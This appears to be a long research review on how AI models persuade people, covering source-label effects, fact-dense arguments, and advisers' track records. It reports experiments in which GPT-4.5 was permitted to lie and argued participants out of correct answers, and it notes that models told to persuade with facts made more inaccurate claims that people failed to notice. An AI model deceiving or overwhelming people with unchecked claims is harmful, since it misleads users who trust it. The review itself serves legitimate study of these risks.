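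Another, much weaker piece of evidence is often cited to show that people yield more readily to machines. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person, then guessed which they had faced. Those who guessed AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent. If people who guessed human had a 50% chance of reaching a given level of agreement, people who guessed AI would have about a 58% chance.

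The researchers assigned opponents at random but couldn't assign participants' guesses about whether they were facing an AI. Suppose GPT-4 sometimes produced an unusually good argument, which both persuaded people and made them suspect a machine. People who changed their minds would then be more likely to guess AI, even if the guess had no influence on them. Salvi and colleagues say they found a correlation and cannot tell the direction of causation.

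### Disliking the author but accepting the argument

Many experiments measure how credible a message seems without checking whether it changes anyone's mind. In these experiments, people usually rate messages attributed to AI as slightly less credible. A meta-analysis of 31 studies of news by Kim, Lee and Park found that people rated both the article and its source as slightly less credible when the article had an AI label. The difference was larger when a human had actually written the text. Outside experiments, AI labels mostly go on text that an AI did write, so the average across these experiments probably overstates how much real labels reduce credibility.

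People's preference for humans is clearer with health advice. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed invented conversations to 1,502 US adults. In each conversation, someone got advice about cholesterol, chest pain or freezing their eggs from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The ratings below cover credibility and whether to follow the advice for cholesterol and chest pain, and overall competence across all three topics.

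| Rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The human nurse's lead was statistically significant on all three measures, but smallest on whether the patient should take the advice, the measure closest to persuasion. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as who gave it. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice 3.12, although both were accurate.

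Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of conventional medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match). They did not have a higher opinion of ChatGPT. An AI that sounds medically qualified but is not part of the medical profession may appeal to people who distrust doctors, and they are among the people whom a false health claim could harm most.

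Other experiments suggest that people penalise the author more than the message. In *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, viewers rated a video's narrator 3.25 when they thought it was an AI and 3.65 when they thought it was human, but their ratings of the video's credibility and effectiveness did not differ significantly. But in *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated the same ChatGPT-written advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they knew its source, and were less inclined to recommend following it.

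These ratings are a poor guide to persuasion partly because they draw attention to the source. Someone asked to rate ChatGPT's advice will think about ChatGPT, while someone asked whether colleges should pay athletes will think about athletes, and may use an argument from the message without caring who supplied it. But the difference in measures can't explain everything, because participants in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues also rated the messages' accuracy, and the labels had no significant effect on those ratings either.

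The penalty may also be disappearing. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short post from either a human journalist or an AI news bot and found no overall difference in credibility, objectivity, bias or accuracy. They found a difference only among people who strongly endorsed the machine heuristic, and only in an analysis they added afterwards. They suggest that people now notice whether a source is human without letting it affect their judgment. But with so few participants, they could easily have missed a penalty as small as the one in the news meta-analysis.

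### True and false posts

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that an AI label made it harder for readers to tell true claims from false ones, a worse result than if it had lowered the credibility of all claims equally. They showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all of them, four from accurate articles and four from rumours that those articles debunked. The researchers randomly chose which posts carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

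A notice that an AI had written the posts lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. It raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points, according to the coefficients in the statistical model. Without the notice, people rated true posts about 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they did not reliably distinguish the two, rating false posts 0.09 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

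Lin and Zhang explain this with the machine heuristic. A false post that sounds factual may benefit from the idea that machines are objective, while a true post that depends on careful explanation may suffer because readers miss a human expert. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether participants reasoned that way. Attributing false food posts to AI gave them a smaller boost among people with more negative attitudes to AI, which fits the explanation, but there was still some boost even in that group. For posts about disease, attitudes made no significant difference to the boost.

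The experiment needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its result. It used only eight posts, the participants were mostly young and well educated, and the researchers had warned them that some posts were incorrect. Lin and Zhang knew of no earlier experiment with the same pattern, and they suggest that more positive attitudes to AI in China may explain it. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it would be a problem for laws that require AI labels, since these laws are partly meant to make readers more careful.

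### Which source seems neutral?

The experiments that measured a change in people's beliefs or opinions still need reconciling with one another.

| Experiment | Who the human was supposed to be | Subject | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | Little-discussed policies | About the same |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | Conspiracies and other unsupported beliefs | About the same |
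| Goel | Expert or layperson | False political beliefs | Weaker than the expert |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee | COVID-19 conspiracies | About half as strong |
| Tomaino | Another participant | Matters of opinion | Stronger |

Messages attributed to an AI were about as persuasive as those attributed to one kind of expert, more persuasive than those attributed to an anonymous participant, and less persuasive than those attributed to a communication student. Competence doesn't explain this pattern, because the AI would then have done worst against experts and best against ordinary people. An older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which Boissin and colleagues cite, also found no consistent advantage for either humans or AI in changing attitudes and behaviour.

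The subject of the message probably matters. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, where a mistake could hurt them, and that opinion of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiments. Opposing the reader's view is not enough to give the AI label an advantage. The chatbots in all four conversation experiments argued against something the participant believed, but only Tomaino and Jung found that the label helped.

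Perceived neutrality fits the pattern better. In the four experiments on opposing messages, people thought the AI was less biased than a human and were more open to it. In the COVID-19 experiment, they thought the AI was less neutral than the supposed human, and it persuaded them less. The researchers estimated that perceived neutrality accounted for about 3.9 points of the 5.9-point gap. But they measured it after the debate, and people who have just changed their minds may decide that whoever persuaded them was fair.

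DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, avoided this problem by changing how neutral the AI seemed beforehand. They surveyed 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among economists on a subject such as rent control or trade deficits. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and the strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. GPT-4.1 then tried to correct the participants' views in a three-round conversation.

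Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, after the strongest warning. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. Warned participants also wrote more and argued more. Tomaino and Jung found that people argue less when they see no point in it, and suspecting political bias seems to give them a reason to argue again.

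Everyone in this experiment knew they were talking to the same AI, so the difference came from what they believed about its motives. In the model from the first section, the warning lowered *h*, the probability that the source is reporting honestly. But most of the persuasive effect remained even with the strongest warning. Participants may have kept some trust in ChatGPT, or they may have found its arguments convincing despite distrusting it. Only experiments that also vary the arguments can distinguish between these explanations.

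### How competent is the AI supposed to be?

An experiment that labels a message as coming from an AI or a human changes many beliefs about the source at once. People may think that the AI knows more but cares less, or that it has no political motives but serves a company that does. If some of these beliefs make the message more persuasive and others make it less so, the label can have no overall effect. To isolate perceived competence, researchers have to compare two AIs that differ only in how competent they seem, and very few have tried this.

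Teigen and colleagues asked 199 British participants to read about a fictional person who was considering, for example, whether to take an invented stomach drug. In the story, the person then saw an argument in favour from an AI, an AI "explicitly trained" on the subject, an average citizen or a professional such as a doctor. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the argument was to persuade the person.

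| Source of the argument | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 77 | 69 | 73 |
| Average UK citizen | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| AI trained on the subject | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| AI | 56 | 50 | 55 |

The differences between the specialist AI and the plain AI were not statistically significant, but neither were those between the human professional and the average citizen. In finance and politics, expertise added about as much to the AI's score as to the human's. With only about 50 people per source, the experiment would probably have missed an effect as large as the one Kumkale and colleagues found for human sources. It is only weak evidence that an AI's stated expertise doesn't matter, and participants were guessing how somebody else would react.

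The comparison between the AI nurse and ChatGPT involved about 500 people for each, so its failure to find a difference in credibility is more informative. However, the description of the AI nurse was supposed to make it seem more competent than ChatGPT, and participants rated it as no more competent. Landrum and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have benefited from its familiarity, or that people already considered general-purpose chatbots competent in medicine.

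A more convincing test would give participants evidence that one AI is more competent than another, such as by showing them exam scores or letting them see how often each AI answers questions correctly before it tries to persuade them. Someone who has received months of correct answers from a chatbot has far better grounds for thinking it competent than someone who has just read that it was trained on medical data.

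## How much of AI's persuasive power comes from its arguments?

An AI can change people's minds by giving them facts and reasons they hadn't considered, or because they defer to it as something that knows better than they do. The label experiments kept the arguments the same and changed what people believed about their source. Other researchers have changed what the AI says while describing it to everyone in much the same way. If facts are the main reason people change their minds, an AI that gives none should persuade few of them, and one that admits it is trying to persuade should do about as well as one that doesn't. If people mostly defer to the AI, it should persuade many of them even without giving reasons.

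So far, the evidence favours facts as the explanation for AI's persuasive power, at least over what people believe. But this explanation overlaps with trust in the source, because readers who haven't checked a fact are taking someone's word for it.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand had earlier found that a short chat in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory the person believes is surprisingly effective at reducing that belief. Their paper *Just the Facts* (2026) examines why. In the first experiment, 1,290 US adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. GPT-4 condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100, with an average of 82. They rated it again after three rounds of conversation with GPT-4. Each version of the experiment changed one element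 of this procedure.

| What the researchers did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told participants that they were in a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Forbade the AI to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

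Two other versions changed the method participants used to rate their belief, and neither made a detectable difference. Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Among participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it in the standard version, compared with 5.7% under the ban. The short replies had about half as many words as the standard ones but two thirds as many factual claims, because GPT-4 mostly cut the friendly remarks and kept the evidence.

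The second experiment involved 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and by 1.4 after an unrelated chat, such as one about whether cats or dogs make better companions. Measured against the unrelated chat, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 100%. The AI can therefore persuade people without several rounds of building rapport or wearing them down.

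When participants in the first experiment explained their reactions, those whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because people who defer to a source may not notice they are doing it.

### What is an AI's bare word worth?

The version without evidence is close to a direct test of deference. GPT-4 had instructions to make clear that it considered the theory false, and participants had read that they would be talking to "an advanced AI". Belief fell only 2.4 points more than after the unrelated chats in the second experiment. That comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and participants.

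Participants moved less than four points, which is far less than the model from the first section predicts. Under that model, someone who is 82% sure of a theory should end up about 32% sure after hearing a source they consider honest and 90% likely to be competent deny it.

They may have discounted the denial in advance. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked expects any respectable source to disagree, so an AI's disagreement gives them hardly any reason to change their mind. They also already had an opinion, which makes a source's credibility matter less. Conspiracy theories are an unusually hard test of whether perceived competence persuades people, and the result may not carry over to questions people ask a chatbot before they have formed a view.

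In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 participants read about an invented city planning a flood barrier and a panel of experts who recommended setting money aside for the barrier's risks. After deciding whether to approve this budget, participants talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts. The researchers had written the assistant's arguments in advance and left out factual claims, so that both sides offered only opinions. Most participants who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and those who trusted the assistant more were more likely to be persuaded.

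Deference seems to explain this result, but the assistant's other advantages may have contributed. It spoke last, answered questions, and ended its replies by encouraging people to reconsider. Every participant talked to it, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds after reading the same objections from someone else. An opinion can also be a good argument even if it contains no facts.

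The effect of banning evidence in the conspiracy experiment is hard to interpret because the ban also changed how GPT-4 argued. Specific empirical claims fell from about 13 per conversation to fewer than one, and GPT-4 instead used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. An AI that answers a question about structural steel with a story may also seem less competent, as authors with weak arguments did in the exam experiment by Petty and colleagues. Some of the drop in persuasion could therefore have come from GPT-4 seeming less credible.

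Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) raise another objection to experiments of this kind in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Forbidding a model to use facts may make it perform worse in general, and it would then persuade less for reasons that have little to do with facts. The versions that kept the evidence don't have this problem, but they can only show that other ingredients were unnecessary.

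### How much does trust add?

Before the conversations, participants rated how much they generally trusted "new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a scale from 1 to 7. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with two earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 people, and found that the effect was about 2.1 points larger for each step up the scale. People with low trust (one standard deviation below average) still moved 10.7 points more than similar people who had chatted about something else, and people with high trust moved 17.4 points more.

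The researchers conclude that trust may modestly help persuasion but isn't necessary for it. The claim that it isn't necessary is well supported. "Modestly" is more debatable, since the high-trust group shifted their views about 60% more than the low-trust group. But people who trust AI may also differ in other ways that make them easier to persuade, and the second experiment alone didn't clearly show this difference. Better evidence that beliefs about the source matter comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison, who randomly assigned warnings about political bias.

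Those warnings concerned honesty. The conspiracy experiments barely tested whether seeming competent made the AI more persuasive, because every version described it as "advanced". Even the participants who were told that it would try to change their minds also read that it was "neutral and non-judgmental", so the disclosure was mild. Boissin and colleagues found that a supposed expert was as persuasive as an AI, but this doesn't settle the question, because people can defer to experts too.

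The samples were also too small to rule out a moderate effect. The comparisons in the first experiment could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard version's effect. If telling people about the AI's aim had reduced its effect by three points, the researchers would probably have missed the difference. Their estimate for that version is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of 2.5.

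### Packing a conversation with facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 LLMs try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The plainest was to be as persuasive as possible, and others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or concentrate on facts and evidence.

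The instruction to use facts moved opinion the most, by 10.6 percentage points, which was 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all combinations of models, training methods and instructions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

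Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message had 66% to 71% of a conversation's effect. That is well within the range that Costello and colleagues allow for, so it conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that a single message about conspiracies did nearly as well as a conversation. Their messages also responded to each participant's own reasons.

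Chen and colleagues failed to replicate the benefit of telling models to use facts. They ran two experiments with a total of 19,145 people on two American disputes, whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The first used exactly the same information instruction as the British research. In neither experiment did it beat a plain instruction to persuade. The second experiment, with newer models, produced these increases in the share of people taking the AI's side, in percentage points:

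| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The large drop for GPT-5 is the most striking result. GPT-4.1 had a smaller drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain, because in the first experiment they were under one point each and could easily be due to chance.

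GPT-5 may have lost a useful tactic when it switched to facts. With the plain instruction, it was exceptionally likely to urge people to act, for example by phoning a state representative, and attitudes tended to change more in conversations with more of this urging. Using more named sources and numbers was not linked to larger changes. But a model is more likely to suggest phoning a politician once the person has started to agree, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion as much as a cause. Familiarity may also matter, because most Americans have heard the arguments about the minimum wage, and a fact they already know gives them no reason to change their minds.

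A capable model told only to persuade may already use plenty of facts, so telling it to use information as well may mostly make it duller. Chen and colleagues' findings are strong evidence against the idea that this instruction always makes models more persuasive, but weaker evidence against the idea that facts persuade.

### Experts against a slower AI

If AI persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly, slowing it down should remove its advantage over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, did research beforehand and competed for £1,000 bonuses, but still moved opinion 6.0 points less than the AI did.

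Some of the debaters then received coaching software, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at important moments. This reduced the gap to 4.1 points. The researchers also limited the AI's speed and length in one version. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. Under the limits it took about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, much like the debaters, and it became 4.2 points less persuasive, which put it level with the coached debaters.

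The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and after adjusting for it, the researchers found no reliable difference between humans and AI. Emphatic language didn't explain the AI's lead, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

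Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the AI beat the experts without being labeled as an AI. Its speed may well have revealed what it was, though, since people rated the slower version as more human.

Speed may also make a source look competent, as length did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Somebody who produces 300 relevant words in a second appears to know the subject thoroughly. The number of claims could have a similar effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may treat many arguments as a sign of a strong case. The limits on the AI can't distinguish this effect from the persuasive force of the claims themselves. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which makes it less likely that length alone was responsible.

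Opinions that rest on a cue should fade faster than those that rest on arguments, so how long the effects lasted offers another clue. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, so there was no sign that the AI had relied more on cues. However, both remaining effects are small, and the comparison of percentages is imprecise.

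### Getting people to act

Facts seem to matter less for what people do than for what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs encourage British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, and to donate to the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies they compared, the one that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

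The eight strategies differed much less in their effect on signing than in their effect on attitudes, and strategies that changed attitudes more did not tend to produce more signatures. One reason may be that the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause and needed a prompt to act rather than more evidence.

More practical facts may still help. In the last of the experiments that compared AI with human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 told people what donations to Save the Children achieve, then the researchers let them give away any part of a £1 bonus. Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Neither set of experiments varied how competent the AI seemed, so they can't establish whether people are more willing to act on advice from an AI they consider knowledgeable.

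### Facts taken on trust

Costello and colleagues classified the claims the AI made about conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, 47% were specific empirical claims, such as a US government institute's figure for how hot a piece of steel had become. A participant who accepts that figure has usually not measured the temperature or read the institute's report. Only 4% were inferences that a reader could assess just by thinking, such as how hard it would be for thousands of people to keep a secret for 50 years. GPT-5.2 used more of these inferences in the second experiment, about 16%.

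Users seldom check the sources an AI cites. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems* (2026) found that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT's users checked the most, and they clicked on about 12% of references. People often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources, even on a system whose references were less accurate. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people described themselves as somewhat more careful. They said they double-checked AI answers to a moderate degree, and 39% said high stakes prompted them to.

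*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to check its answer against other sources, so the people who most need to check a persuasive AI may be the least likely to do so.

The model from the first section can show how a source's reputation and its facts together affect a listener's belief. Suppose a listener gives a claim H a 30% chance, and the source mentions a fact that has an 80% chance of being true if H is true and a 20% chance if H is false. A listener who confirms the fact should raise their belief in H to 63%. One who has only the source's word should raise it by less, depending on *c* (perceived competence). The second column assumes three such facts, independent of each other given whether H is true.

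| How the listener treats the facts | Belief in H after one fact | Belief in H after three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Checks them and finds them true | 63% | 96% |
| Takes the source's word, *c* = 0.9 | 55% | 89% |
| Takes the source's word, *c* = 0.2 | 35% | 44% |

A reputation for competence makes each unchecked fact more persuasive, so it should be most useful to an AI that supplies many of them. After three facts, for example, a listener who thinks highly of the source might be twice as sure as one who doesn't. Removing the facts would eliminate the whole effect, so an experimenter who did only that might wrongly conclude that reputation played no part. Testing whether reputation has this effect would require varying both the facts and the AI's apparent competence, and Costello and colleagues varied only the facts.

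False claims persuade people the same way true ones do, and Costello and others have found that LLMs can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In the British political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate, but instructing the most persuasive models to use facts made them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. The researchers estimate that about 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, compared with 16% on average.

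The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it didn't become more persuasive. That was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

People did not seem to notice when claims were inaccurate. In the contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot, as much as those who heard more accurate ones.

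## Do people follow an AI into error after it has been right?

A source's track record is how often it has been right in a person's earlier dealings with it. Researchers can vary an AI's track record without changing its name or description, which tests the effect of perceived competence more directly than giving it a label such as "expert AI model". But this doesn't isolate competence completely, because an adviser can be wrong either from not knowing the answer or from lying, so a run of correct answers makes it seem honest as well as competent.

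Long before chatbots, psychologists ran experiments in which people made a judgment, received advice and then decided whether to revise it. People generally came to rely more on human advisers who had been accurate, and later studies found the same for automated advisers. But those advisers mostly gave a number, a choice between two options or a fixed text. A chatbot can also explain its answer and respond to objections, which might make a poor adviser easier or harder to detect.

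*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with an AI adviser. People followed its wrong advice more often after it had been right, but only if they had learned that it was right. When they had not, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had been right.

### Five conversations with an adviser

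Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options and a definite answer. For example, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool (it goes down). The researchers had picked questions that people find hard, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

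They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The first four conversations established its record. They covered two questions that the participant had been very sure about and got right, and two that the participant had been very sure about and got wrong. For each participant, the AI argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

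The last three columns of the table show how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. A confidence of zero means a pure guess.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Confidence in own answer | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
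| 3, AI | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students answered a final question on which they were close to guessing. Among those whose AI had been wrong four times in a row, 61% took its advice, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. About 40% would have switched by chance, so the AI still had some influence. When the AI with a perfect record argued for a false answer, 96% accepted it, though only 24 people were in that position.

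The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. Its final question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. When the AI had a perfect record and participants had received feedback, it talked two thirds of them out of a correct answer they had been 95% sure of. After a record of errors, it persuaded about a fifth, which was not reliably more than chance.

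Everyone who received feedback also learned that two of the four answers they had felt sure of were wrong, which may have made them more willing to give up their fifth. This can't explain the gap between 67% and 21%, because it was true of both groups.

Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer, without a conversation. Overall, conversations persuaded 42% and hints 17%. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from an AI that had always been right, and 6% followed one from an AI that had always been wrong. The preregistered test showed no sign that the AI's record mattered more in conversations than in hints, although a secondary measure of confidence weakly suggested that it did. People may have learned only that the AI's answer was a good predictor of the right one, without developing anything like a relationship with the AI.

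These effects are much larger than the roughly 10-point shifts in the political and conspiracy experiments, probably in part because few people mind being wrong about topics like canoes. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers, and they had only five short chats with the adviser, all in one sitting. The results apply better to everyday factual questions than to politics or to a chatbot that someone has used for a year.

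### When nobody reveals the right answer

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was. In the second experiment, with 128 students, the AI persuaded about nine in ten whatever its record. In the third, the AI that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive than the one that had always been right (48% compared with 38%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

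The design accounts for part of this. In every group, the AI agreed with two of the participant's four confident answers and disputed the other two. Participants who never learned the correct answers would therefore have seen little difference between a perfect adviser and a very bad one. The questions were also unusually deceptive: across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Confident answers are normally right more often than that, so people would have better grounds to suspect a chatbot that kept contradicting them.

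Earlier experiments suggest that people can judge advisers without knowing the right answers. Jones and colleagues recount that when Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to date historical events, participants learned which advisers were poor without being given the answers. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 looks ignorant even to someone who couldn't name the right year. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works as long as people are usually right themselves.

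People can also use professional knowledge to judge an AI's recommendations without feedback. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly from nursing, trusted an AI's incorrect recommendations substantially less than its correct ones before anyone told them which were which.

However, people can notice a bad answer from an AI without coming to distrust the AI. In the third experiment, students who received no feedback resisted false answers in the early conversations. When they disagreed with the AI, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. By the fifth conversation, those who had resisted its false answers were no warier of it than anyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that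 the AI was unreliable.

### What should a good record do to belief?

In the model from the first section, a competent source is right 95% of the time and a guesser 50%. The chance of four correct answers in a row is 0.95⁴, or about 0.815, for a competent source and 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, for a guesser, so a competent source is about 13 times as likely to get all four right. After hearing four correct answers, a listener who began with *c* (perceived competence) at 0.5 should therefore raise it to about 0.93.

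Suppose the source then asserts something false, to which the listener gives a 5% chance.

| What the listener knows of the source's record | *c* | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 12% |
| Four answers, checked and all correct | 0.93 | 37% |
| Four answers, unchecked, on questions the listener knew nothing about | 0.5 | 12% |
| Four answers, checked, two correct and two wrong | 0.03 | 5% |

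Four successes bring most of the available benefit. In this model, the belief can't rise above 50% however long the record is, because even a competent source is wrong one time in 20.

Unchecked answers should not change *c* if the listener had no idea what the right answers were, because a guesser is as likely as an expert to give any particular answer. But a listener may well remember four plausible, unchecked answers as four successes. That listener will end up 37% sure of the false claim, 25 points higher than they should be.

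Listeners who have their own opinions can judge a source by how often it agrees with them, even when its answers go unchecked. Someone who is 90% sure of each of four answers, and hears the source agree with two and dispute two, should lower *c* from 0.5 to about 0.19. The students who received no feedback were in roughly this position, so they had reason to trust both the good and the bad adviser less over time. The second experiment found no such decline. However, the calculation leaves out the AI's explanations, and a convincing explanation can lead listeners to take a disagreement as a correction.

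The model also predicts that people who are only 37% sure of a false claim will keep their original answer, but 67% of the students switched. The AI's arguments probably account for much of this gap, since only 25% switched when it gave an answer without arguments.

People adjust their trust in an AI to its track record more slowly than Bayes' theorem implies they should. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) had 240 Americans work through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. After each problem, they learned whether the AI had been right and estimated its chance of being right next time. Their estimates moved in the correct direction, but only about half as far as they should have. If the listener in the example moved half as far, *c* would reach 0.71 instead of 0.93, and belief in the false claim would be about 19%.

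This average combines two different reactions. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback, while the rest moved at about 95% of the Bayesian rate. People may therefore ignore most results and react almost fully to a few. However, leaving out the unchanged estimates would make the rest look more responsive anyway, and some people may have rounded away small changes. Estimates were more likely to change after a surprising result, such as a mistake by an AI that the person expected to be right.

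### Trust that starts high

In a study by Jones and colleagues, the AI was highly persuasive from the first conversation. The researchers had expected participants to be wary at first and to rely on the AI more as it proved reliable. The main effect of its track record was that a bad one reduced the AI's influence.

Their fourth experiment tested this with 263 American adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the person taking the advice was not told which. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, the AI won 83% of disagreements and the human won 50%. After four correct answers, the AI won 90% and the human 51%, but neither increase was statistically significant. After a mixed record, the AI won 55%.

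An asymmetry like this can be rational. If a listener starts with *c* at 0.9, four checked successes can raise it only to 0.99, while a single checked mistake should lower it to 0.47. When people abandon a machine after seeing it err, part of what looks like algorithm aversion may be the normal loss of trust that follows when they expected a lot from it.

"Lost, not earned" is nonetheless a little too strong. The comparison between the first and last conversations was unfair to the AI, because it was arguing for the truth in most of the first disagreements but only about half of the last ones. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers added afterwards, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90%. In the third experiment, too, the AI with a perfect record succeeded 67% of the time when participants knew about the record, and 38% when they didn't. A good record seems to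 help the AI most when it has to overcome a firm opinion.

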